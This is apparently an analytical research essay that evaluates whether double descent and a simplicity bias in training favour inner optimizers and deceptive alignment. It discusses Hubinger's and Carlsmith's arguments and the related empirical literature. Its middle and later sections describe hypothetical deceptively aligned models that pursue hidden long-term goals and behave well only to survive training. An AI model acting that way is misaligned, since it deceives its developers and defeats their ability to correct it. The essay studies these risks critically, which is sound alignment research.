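Maxwell, who had asked Hubinger what "simple" meant, gave two curves as examples. A tall square wave, which jumps up and down at regular intervals, has a short description but isn't smooth. A random walk with small steps never moves far at once, but describing it means listing every step, which takes about 1,000 bits for 1,000 steps up or down.

None of the measures is clearly right for deep networks. According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), the proofs that training finds minimum-norm solutions mostly cover restricted cases, and description length is hard to compute for the functions that networks learn. The paper proposes another measure, based on how nonlinear a function is.

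### What extra features guarantee

One version of Hubinger's claim can be proved. Suppose the features of a small linear model are a subset of those of a larger one, and the small model fits the training data perfectly with minimum-norm coefficients $w$. Give the larger model the same coefficients on the shared features and zero on all the others. It then makes the same predictions, so it also fits perfectly, and its coefficients have the same sum of squares. If $X$ and $X'$ contain the training examples' features in the small and large models, then

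$$\min_{X'w'=y} |w'|^2 \;\le\; |(w, 0)|^2 \;=\; |w|^2 \;=\; \min_{Xv=y} |v|^2$$

The minimum norm of a perfect fit therefore can't rise as one adds features.

The same reasoning works for any measure of simplicity that depends only on the function, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a larger model can compute everything a smaller one can, its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple as the smaller model's. Wider networks usually meet this condition, because the extra units can have outgoing weights of zero. It is harder to show that training finds such a simple fit. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks in general.

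A smaller norm also doesn't necessarily mean a simpler function. Suppose the second feature in the example above is an exact copy of the first. A model with one copy needs a coefficient of 1. A model with 100 copies can give each a coefficient of 0.01, which reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01, but it computes the same function.

The minimum-norm solution also depends on the features' units. In the original units, it relies on both features equally. If we measure the second feature in units a tenth the size, the training example becomes $(1, 10)$, and the solution becomes almost sparse, getting 99 percent of its prediction from the second feature.

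The polynomial demonstration by Nakkiran and colleagues, which turned out to depend on how its terms were scaled, is an example of this. They built their curves from Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials, instead of the ordinary powers $1, x, x^2, \ldots$ A commenter on Hubinger's first post switched to ordinary powers and reported that a fit of degree 100,000 looked worse than one of degree 20. Nakkiran compared this choice to the choice of architecture in a neural network, which also changes the solutions that gradient descent favors. The minimum norm can't rise with the degree in either version, by the proof above, but only the Legendre version predicted well at high degrees. The commenter also pointed out that the preference for small coefficients comes from starting at zero and not necessarily from gradient descent itself.

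A designer can also build in a preference for low-degree terms. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* penalizes the coefficient $w_j$ of $x^j$ by $\gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, so the penalty is heavier on higher-degree terms. On three test problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, regardless of the amount of data. This penalty does favor simple curves, but it does so because it weights the coefficients unequally, whereas a plain sum of squares gives the coefficients of $x$ and $x^{15}$ the same weight.

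The norm and the test error can even follow different curves. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes linear models in which, as features are added, the norm of the solution rises to a peak and then falls, while the test error has no peak.

### Inductive bias as a tiebreaker

When Shah asked why an inductive bias would help only past the interpolation threshold, Hubinger replied that the bias mostly selects among solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and that at the threshold there are hardly any to choose from. He added that training longer makes more solutions reachable, which might explain double descent over training time.

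Shah said he would accept this if it were how training worked. But developers usually include a penalty on large weights, which applies at every step and to models of every size. If the bias came from somewhere else, he wanted to know what in training made it act as a tiebreaker and have no effect before the threshold.

Linear regression suggests that they were describing biases of different strengths. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

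$$|Xw - y|^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

If $\lambda$ is tiny, the penalty matters only when choosing between fits that are almost equally good. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small but makes the model fit the training data less accurately. The next table applies this to the earlier case with two features, true coefficients $(1, 1)$ and two noisy examples that nearly repeat each other. It shows the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

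| Penalty $\lambda$ | One example (past the threshold) | Both examples (at the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| none, minimum-norm solution | 1.70 | 17.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.70 | 16.75 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.23 |

The tiny penalty barely reduces the error at the threshold, which is consistent with Hubinger's account. The larger one removes most of the error there, as Shah expected of a bias that operates throughout. Without an explicit penalty, the preference for small coefficients in linear models only selects among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Shah's doubts about double descent over training time remain, because gradient descent would have to memorize the noise in a harmful way and later switch to a harmless one. Hubinger's idea that more solutions become reachable allows for this but doesn't show that it happens.

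Hubinger's Bayesian sketch, in which a "likelihood descent" is followed by a "prior descent," raises the same issue. Shah objected that the prior should count from the start. He also considered whether a peak could occur even if the true hypothesis were available all along. It could if a nearly correct hypothesis happened to predict the noise and so scored higher than both the truth and a hypothesis that memorized the data. He thought someone could engineer such a case but didn't expect it to arise naturally. He eventually granted that double descent would make sense if the prior had no effect until after the threshold, but said that this would itself need explaining.

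Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, tested how double descent changes when training makes fuller use of the prior. They trained ResNet-18s of various widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 20 percent of them shuffled. Ordinary SGD produced double descent. Averaging the predictions of many parameter settings around a single solution made the peak in test error smaller. Also averaging over several independently trained solutions removed the peak, and wider networks then always did better, even with the shuffled labels.

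The experiment gives some support to both sides. The prior built into these networks seems to be useful at the threshold, as Shah thought it should be, and ordinary training seems to underuse it, as Hubinger suggested. However, averaging also cancels out differences between training runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any single wide network is simpler than a narrow one, and an average of ten networks takes more space to describe than one of them.

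### Smoothness

The evidence that larger networks are simpler is strongest if simple means smooth. A standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that caused it. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers use upper and lower bounds. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), three bounds for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, as did the test loss. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern for a lower bound and an upper bound.

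*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) instead measures how sharply the training loss changes as one alters the input near each training example. This sharpness correlated strongly with test error, even though the training loss itself has no double descent.

These measurements avoid the circularity because they don't use test error. They also agree with Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent in simpler models. But they compare networks of different widths trained on the same images, and they don't measure description length, which can be as great for a smooth function as for Maxwell's random walk.

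### Effective dimensionality

In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson count how many directions in parameter space the training data has pinned down. If moving the parameters in some direction quickly raises the training loss, the data has determined them in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, it hasn't. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure this curvature, and the effective dimensionality is

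$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

where $z$ is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than $z$ adds about 1 to the total, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. With $z = 1$ and eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01, for example, the effective dimensionality is 1.91, although there are three parameters.

A small experiment illustrates why this might measure simplicity. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving its parameters a long way in the 500 flattest directions didn't change how it classified any point, but moving them about a hundredth as far in the three most curved directions substantially changed its decision boundary. A description of the network could therefore leave out a lot of detail about its parameters.

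They then trained ResNet18s of various widths on CIFAR-100. Among networks that had nearly fit their training data, the wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. The table compares effective dimensionality with several other measures that also use only the training data or the weights. The figures are correlations across networks with a training loss below 0.1.

| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Correlation with test error |
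|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity to random changes in the weights | −0.84 | −0.74 |
| The same, with changes scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The path-norm combines the squared weights along every path from input to output. Its logarithm did about as well as effective dimensionality, though Maddox and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on details such as the range of model sizes. Sensitivity to random changes had the wrong sign, since the wider networks predicted better but were more sensitive, and so less flat by that measure. Whether larger networks count as flatter therefore depends on how one measures flatness.

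The choice of measure can make the argument circular again. Maddox and colleagues took the logarithm of the path-norm after trying many ways to make that measure perform reasonably. If researchers pick a measure of simplicity because it tracks test error, that correlation is weaker evidence that simplicity causes good predictions.

Maddox and colleagues estimated effective dimensionality from 100 eigenvalues per ResNet, so their estimates couldn't exceed 100. Another problem is that effective dimensionality depends on how a network represents its function. Suppose a tiny network computes $abx$ and has to fit the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ under squared error. Setting $(a, b)$ to $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$ gives the same function, $x$. But between the first setting and the second, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian rises from 4 to about 200, and the effective dimensionality with $z =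 1$ rises from 0.80 to 0.995. The sum of the squared parameters also rises, from 2 to about 100. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and compare only networks with the same parameterization.

In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the training inputs, so the minimum-norm solution $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the sparse solution $(1, 0)$ and an absurd one such as $(100, -99)$ all have the same effective dimensionality. In this setting, effective dimensionality describes what the data can determine about any solution, so it can't be used to tell which perfect fit is simplest.

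Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters, offers a measure that avoids the problem of representation. The measure is how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the loss is required to be closer to its minimum. If two parameters both matter, requiring the loss to be 100 times closer shrinks this volume by a factor of 100. If only one matters, the volume shrinks by a factor of 10. This rate, called the local learning coefficient, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In the example with $abx$, the coefficient is ½ at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$.

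*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects this coefficient to description length by proving that a particular code for the model and data has a long-run overhead that depends on the coefficient. Solutions with more redundancy therefore take fewer bits to encode. This strengthens the link between flat regions and compression, but it doesn't establish that the coefficient falls as networks grow.

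### Share of parameter space

If we pick a network's parameters at random, some functions will come up far more often than others. The probability of each function is its share of parameter space, weighted by how likely the random draw is to land there. These probabilities are related to description length, because an efficient code uses about $k$ bits for a function with probability $2^{-k}$. For example, a function that comes up once in a million draws would take about 20 bits. But this code depends on the architecture, and a function with a short description in it may have a long one in an ordinary programming language, or the reverse.

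In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether SGD finds functions in proportion to these shares. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from different random starting points, stopping each run once the network labeled every training image correctly. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allow about $10^{30}$ distinct functions.

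Mingard and colleagues compared the functions SGD found with an estimate of those one would get by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. SGD and random sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. A few dozen functions made up 90 percent of the probability under each method. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. They found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD, and concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

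Wilson and Izmailov cite a result that suggests the same thing. Passing CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights raised the test accuracy of a simple classifier from 54 to 71 percent.

Mingard and colleagues' results are good evidence of a strong bias, but weaker evidence that the bias favors short descriptions. In this experiment, they measured complexity by the share of inputs close to a decision boundary, which is closer to smoothness than to description length. They also didn't test whether the bias gets stronger with size. They used wide networks throughout because they estimated the random samples with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also counted two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 test digits, even if they behaved differently on other kinds of input.

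Later studies that sampled parameters directly got conflicting results, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tries to reconcile. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 training examples and found that randomly sampled networks that fit the data generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical solutions often generalized at least as well as SGD's, though in one example their advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

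Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters. Randomly chosen weights would almost never fit hundreds of images, so they estimated how many parameter settings had each combination of training and test accuracy using a method from statistical physics, which steers a random walk away from accuracies it has often visited. They tested 30, 300 and 600 training images and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This suggests that SGD contributes a lot when data is scarce, and that the architecture's bias explains more of the result as data becomes plentiful.

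They also criticize the idea that networks generalize because good solutions take up more of parameter space. Whether a solution is good depends on the test data, so calling the large regions "good" restates what needs explaining. They prefer to say that the architecture favors simple functions, which tend to generalize when the task is also simple.

A preference for simplicity can also hurt learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies transformers on logical functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Their preference for simple functions was so extreme that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. The network with the stronger preference for simplicity therefore does not always generalize better.

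### Compressed size

The clearest link between short descriptions and good predictions is a mathematical bound. If one fixes a code before seeing the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the length of the model's code in bits and $m$ is the number of training examples. This resembles the classical bound for a finite set of candidates, but it depends on the length of one model's code instead of the total number of models.

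CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If a network made no errors on them and could be encoded in 4,000 bits, its true error would be at most 17 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 40,000 bits, the bound would be 53 percent. A million uncompressed 32-bit parameters would give a bound far above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. To get a useful bound, one has to compress the network enormously.

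*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that large networks are simple in a precise sense, citing published bounds on their error. One bound guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

The bound supports inferring good predictions from compression, but Hubinger needed to infer simplicity from good predictions. The bound doesn't support that inference, because a network might predict well without having a short code. The guarantee holds because there are few short codes. It would hold equally for a coding scheme that gave the shortest descriptions to convoluted functions, so it doesn't depend on simplicity in the everyday sense. It is therefore compatible with Sterkenburg and colleagues' doubts about whether simplicity as such explains good predictions.

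The same paper goes further and claims that, after training, models with more parameters can take up less memory than models with fewer. This would be close to what Hubinger suspected in 2019. One piece of evidence is that wider ResNets have lower effective dimensionality, but this is only indirectly related to file size. Another is a finding that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions, but that concerns the models' output, not the space needed to store them. The most direct evidence is a set of compression bounds for networks of different sizes. Past the peak, larger networks had similar training error but compressed better.

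That last result fits premise 4 well, at least for the networks tested. The paper calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions, but suggests that flat regions take up a larger share of parameter space in larger networks, so training finds them more easily. It supports this partly with an experiment in which random guessing generalized about as well as SGD, but Pakman and colleagues note that Peleg and Hein attribute that result to how the experimenters initialized the networks and normalized the loss. The papers on effective dimensionality, Bayesian averaging and compression share an author, Andrew Gordon Wilson, so they aren't fully independent.

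Hubinger doubted that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain so much noise. But most of that noise comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which a program can rerun. If the computation is exactly repeatable, one can reproduce the trained weights from the training code, the dataset and a short random seed. The weights' Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be much greater than the combined length of those three, however many parameters there are. The CIFAR-10 training images take up about 150 megabytes before compression, so for that dataset the limit matters only for networks whose weights take up more space than that. The limit shows that complexity needn't keep growing with network size, but it doesn't show that complexity falls.

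All these comparisons hold the dataset fixed, and more data can make a more complicated function worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it gets wrong. Suppose that color predicts 95 percent of the labels in a dataset and shape predicts all of them, but the shape rule takes 100 more bits to describe. Recording the exceptions to the color rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the color rule gives the shorter description up to about 350 examples, and the shape rule does after that. Marty and colleagues found that the features networks relied on changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts. Developers usually enlarge their models and datasets together, so a newer, larger network may well have learned a more complicated function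 than its predecessor, even if it would learn the simpler function when both were trained on the same data.

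## Does simplicity favor inner optimizers?

Even if training favors simple solutions, Hubinger's argument still depends on premise 5, that inner optimizers are simple, compressed policies. Double descent is not evidence for this premise, because it concerns test error, not the kind of algorithm a network runs. The argument for premise 5 is separate and concerns how compactly a search process can encode behavior.

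### Search as compression

A network that has to name the first turn on the best route between any two of 1,000 towns could store a table with 999,000 entries, one for each combination of start and destination. Or it could store a map with a few thousand roads and a short route-finding procedure, and work out each answer when needed. This is the sense in which Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out. They add that a system needs less information in advance about the important features of its environment if it can work them out while running.

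John Wentworth develops the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search?* (2022). He uses "search" to mean a process that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves smaller problems, such as finding one to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any destination can handle them all, so a network needs to store it only once.

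Practical search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to avoid examining every option. If each goal needed its own heuristics, storing them could use up the space that search had saved. Wentworth replies that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. Someone with a full calendar should start by looking for a free slot, whether the goal is to buy groceries or to see a film. General methods can also produce heuristics, for example by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line helps show which real paths to try first.

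In the comments, Thane Ruthenis gave a reason other than simplicity to expect search. An agent that keeps meeting new situations can't have memorized the right responses, so training it on such situations directly rewards general problem-solving. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this. Ruthenis's argument may be better than the one from simplicity, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about inductive bias.

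### Compressible functions and loops

Maxwell had already objected that optimizers and the solutions SGD finds could both be compressible without overlapping. In the same comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, he suggested that agents may come from the act of compression rather than from compressibility. The route table, for example, is highly compressible because a map and a short program can regenerate it, but it contains neither of them. If a road closes, a network that searches a map can find a detour once the map is updated, while the table still gives the old route. A large network might therefore compute a function that has a short description without running anything like that description.

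Another objection is that search usually repeats one step many times, and a feedforward network can't loop. A computer program needs only a few extra characters to repeat a step. In a feedforward network, information passes through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so if one step of a search takes 1,000 weights, 20 steps take 20,000. Gradient descent would also have to learn the step 20 times, because it adjusts each layer separately and can't copy a useful step from one layer to the next. A recurrent network feeds its results back through the same weights, so it needs only 1,000 weights for any number of steps.

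Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are closer to feedforward networks in this respect. They apply the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), but in parallel. Within one pass, a layer's output never returns to that layer, so each further step of a sequential computation needs another layer.

The objection has much less force against models that reason in text, though it still applies within a single pass. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model applies the same weights repeatedly to its earlier results. A model that reasons at length in writing can therefore run a long search with only one step of it stored in the weights, provided it can put the intermediate results into words.

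### Vendrov's argument about computation

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes the broader objection that short programs are often slow. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. For ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while ordinary methods need a few dozen comparisons. Human programmers often prefer short code because their own time costs more than the computer's.

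Training a network is a different problem because the architecture fixes how much computation is available, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within that limit. Search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy, so Vendrov thinks training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics." He accepts that double descent shows a bias toward simpler models, but he thinks gradient descent is biased toward small weights rather than short programs.

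Vendrov allows for some exceptions. Training might still produce search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes. Future training methods might also put models under the kind of pressure that evolution put on brains, whose design has to fit into a genome. And his argument doesn't cover systems that, like a thermostat, pursue a goal without comparing options.

Much of the discussion that followed was about what counts as search. Vendrov used the word for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth replied that people planning a shopping trip rarely compare complete plans, and instead deal with the tightest constraint first and break the rest into smaller problems. Vendrov called this reasoning "not very search-like." Another commenter thought that the absence of search in Vendrov's narrow sense would matter little for alignment. *Searching for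 Search* (2022) concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is."

Wentworth's broader definition fits the alignment concern better, because a system that plans by breaking down problems could pursue a wrong goal as competently as one that loops over candidates. But it makes the claim about compactness less obvious, because a store of abstractions and heuristics might not be short the way a bare loop is.

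Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics. He thought the point about reusing one procedure for smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks. He still rejected the compression argument, at least for the machine learning of the time.

Wentworth had defended that argument by saying that the fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to vary, and the more likely training is to find it. Vendrov replied that it should then be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that having half of all directions free would be enough to make a policy very easy to find. This seems right, since even 100 free parameters with ten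 distinguishable values each multiply the number of settings that implement the policy by $10^{100}$. But any policy that leaves parameters unused has this advantage. It favors search only if search needs fewer parameters than the alternatives, and the objection about loops is a reason to doubt that.

### From simplicity to deception

Hubinger's step from simplicity to deception relied partly on an older argument about the universal prior, which gives a $k$-bit program a weight of about $2^{-k}$, however long it takes to run. A program that simulates a universe with simple laws could be quite short. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and realize that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make predictions. They could then make their universe's output match the data until a false prediction would benefit them. If this program were 100 bits shorter than an honest model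 of the data, it would get $2^{100}$ times the weight.

This is a reason to worry about a preference for short programs with no limit on running time. It has little bearing on neural networks, which couldn't run such a simulation.

A natural response is to favor programs that need little computation. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a "daemon," meaning an agent with goals of its own. This seems unlikely, because the agent would use logic gates to work out that it should cooperate, and removing those gates should leave a smaller circuit that still performs the task. Christiano explains that this is hard to prove because the agent's workings might be so well disguised that no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one.

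Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that if the fastest way to solve some tasks is to run a learning process inside the circuit, and this learning sometimes produces deceptive behavior, then there is a task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. Vendrov notes that this is a worst-case result and doubts its premise that search is the most efficient method for the tasks and architectures now in use. In Hubinger's construction, the learning process inside the circuit causes the deception, and minimizing the circuit only fails to remove it.

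Simplicity and speed may favor different models. A deceptive model's goal might have a very short description, but whenever the model acts, it has to work out that doing what training rewards is the best way to achieve that goal, which takes extra computation.

### The argument in Hubinger's 2022 talk

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training and fully understand what their developers want. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the developers want. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well to survive training.

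In one of the talk's two scenarios, where training always ends up at the simplest model that fits the data, Hubinger treats a model's length as a sum:

$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{world model}) + L(\text{search procedure}) + L(\text{objective})$$

All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only the last term differs. The internally aligned model has to specify the whole intended goal, and the corrigible one has to specify exactly whose wishes count. The deceptive model can use the shortest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. Hubinger expects the deceptive model to become the shortest of the three as the intended goal gets more complicated.

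A commenter objected that a deceptive model also needs a representation of the training objective, since it has to follow that objective to survive training. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal, with little or no added complexity. Xu had made much the same point in 2020. Hubinger thinks the pointer from the model's goal to that representation is hard to get right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a person raised the duckling.

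In the talk's other scenario, which doesn't depend on double descent, the path of training matters. A model first picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal, then learns about the world, including its own training, faster than those stand-ins improve. Gradient descent could use this knowledge to replace the stand-ins with an accurate pointer to that goal. Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn them into long-term goals, since the model's own planning then leads it to behave well. The same commenter doubted that this change is easy, because a model has to be able to plan over long periods before it can have long-term goals.

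### What double descent adds to the talk

Hubinger thinks deceptive models do worse only on speed, so developers might avoid deception by favoring models that compute less. He argues that such models would predict too badly to compete, and he uses double descent as evidence. He shows one of the curves that Nakkiran and colleagues measured for translation, in which the smallest transformer that fits its training data almost perfectly has the worst test loss. Hubinger concludes that real-world data fits a preference for simplicity, not speed.

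The curve is weak evidence for this. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of their transformers, so the smaller ones do less arithmetic but take just as many sequential steps. The extra reasoning that Hubinger expects of a deceptive model would need more steps. The peak can also be explained without speed. In linear regression, it comes from how the model fits noise, and a suitable penalty on large coefficients removes it without adding any computation to a prediction. Models slightly smaller than the one at the peak leave some training error, but they are faster and have lower test error. The curve is therefore a reason not to demand a perfect fit from the fewest possible parameters, but hardly a reason to reject a milder preference for speed.

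Someone in the audience asked whether Hubinger would be more optimistic about speed if double descent turned out to be irrelevant. He answered that double descent was "a piece of evidence about the problem" and not the problem itself. He also predicted that double descent would disappear if models were made available in order of simplicity, starting with the simplest. Nakkiran and colleagues' weight decay experiment comes close to testing this, because weakening the penalty allows larger and larger weights. Test error still went through a double descent, so the prediction seems to have failed if small weights count as simple. Hubinger could reply that by simplicity he meant short descriptions, but then evidence about the size of weights wouldn't support his view either.

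Without double descent, the argument from simplicity looks like this:

1. Training ends up at the simplest model that behaves perfectly in training.
2. Such models differ in length only in their objectives.
3. A deceptive model can have the shortest objective.
4. A deceptive model needs more computation, but this counts for less than its simplicity.

Double descent supported only the fourth step. Hubinger also argues for that step by saying that developers keep building larger models because they perform better, so they are unlikely to accept strict limits on computation. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on double descent, though developers also pay for computation and so have reasons to want fast models. Removing double descent from the talk therefore changes little. The first three steps are more doubtful, and double descent doesn't help with the second or third.

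### Carlsmith on which simplicity and how much

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), finds most discussions of this topic vague about what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, because training has to work within the number available. The two measures can differ a lot. Twenty identical copies of a search step can be written as a short program, but they take up twenty times as many parameters as one copy. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable, because that would make a preference for simplicity true by definition.

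He questions the assumption that models differ only in their goals. A deceptive model has to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop, and this could take extra parameters as well as extra time.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a deceptive model also needs a concept of honesty, so it saves only on the parameters that turn a concept into a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive model saves about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion.

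How much this matters depends on why training would favor simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. A simpler goal might free up parameters that the model can use to perform better, in which case 50 parameters in a trillion are negligible. Or SGD might select for simplicity in addition to performance. Carlsmith mentions double descent over training time as a possible sign of this additional criterion, because longer training leads from one perfect fit to another that generalizes better.

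If the additional criterion worked like a prior that halves a model's probability for every extra bit, a saving of 50 bits would make the deceptive goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore reassuring only if simplicity matters mainly through performance. In his talk, Hubinger said that a disadvantage of 10 bits for aligned models might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 bits might require developers to redesign training. He didn't know which figure was closer to the truth. Carlsmith suggests that even a disadvantage of 100 bits could be small. If each training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome it, provided that an aligned model performs enough better to make those steps worthwhile.

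Carlsmith also points out that if training selects the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He is skeptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path. If concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, that should also favor the intended goal.

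### Evidence of learned search

Researchers can now look for search inside networks instead of inferring it from simplicity. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network that plays Sokoban using channels that represent planned paths across the board and small groups of weights, called kernels, that extend these paths. In one test, the researchers altered the weights so that the plan's activations traveled farther without fading, and the network then solved the level. This shows that the network uses these activations to choose its moves.

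*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for grading findings about planning in agents of this kind. According to the checklist, researchers should be able to read consequences several moves ahead from the network's internal state much more accurately than from a suitable baseline. The agent should also refine its plan over repeated internal steps, revise routes that are blocked or inferior, and extend several partial plans at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A network that did all this would be searching even in Vendrov's narrow sense.

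Sokoban is close to the exceptions Vendrov allowed for, since it offers few shortcuts and the network is recurrent. Chess is a harder test of his view. In 2022, he was unsure whether the network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, searches when it proposes a move without the system's separate search program. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites later work that found mechanisms for looking a few moves ahead in superhuman chess networks. One would also expect networks to look only a few moves ahead if each further step needs its own layers.

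*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence for planning in language models. Probing tests whether one can read information about future output from a model's internal activations. Activation patching tests whether the model uses that information, by replacing some of the activations and checking whether the output changes. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found signs of planning at line breaks. *Where's the Plan?* finds that strong probing results don't imply that a model uses the information, and that whether a model uses it depends on the model's size and architecture. But models of different sizes also differ in ability, so this finding doesn't show that a preference for simplicity produces planning.

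None of this evidence shows a network with a goal different from the one it was trained on. The Sokoban network plans how to get boxes onto targets, which is what the puzzle requires. Finding out what a large language model is planning for is much harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of attempts to work out the algorithms inside networks, describes a substantial gap between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in frontier systems.

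## Are frontier models in the regime these results describe?

Hubinger's claim that larger models are simpler covers only models with zero training error. The networks in the double descent experiments reached zero or near-zero training error by going through a small dataset many times. Frontier language models are trained in several stages that use vastly different amounts of data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller collection of example answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers of its own. The 2019 inference could therefore apply to one stage and not another.

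### Shah's objection

Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, as GPT-2 was. In the comments on issue 78 of the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that people are too, since they do far too badly on memory tests to have fit everything they experience. A reader answered that a brain might be able to memorize much more than it usually does, as some savants seem to show. Shah replied that spare capacity wasn't enough for Hubinger's argument, which applies only to models that have reached zero training loss. He added that the brain needs many of its synapses for other jobs, such as controlling the body.

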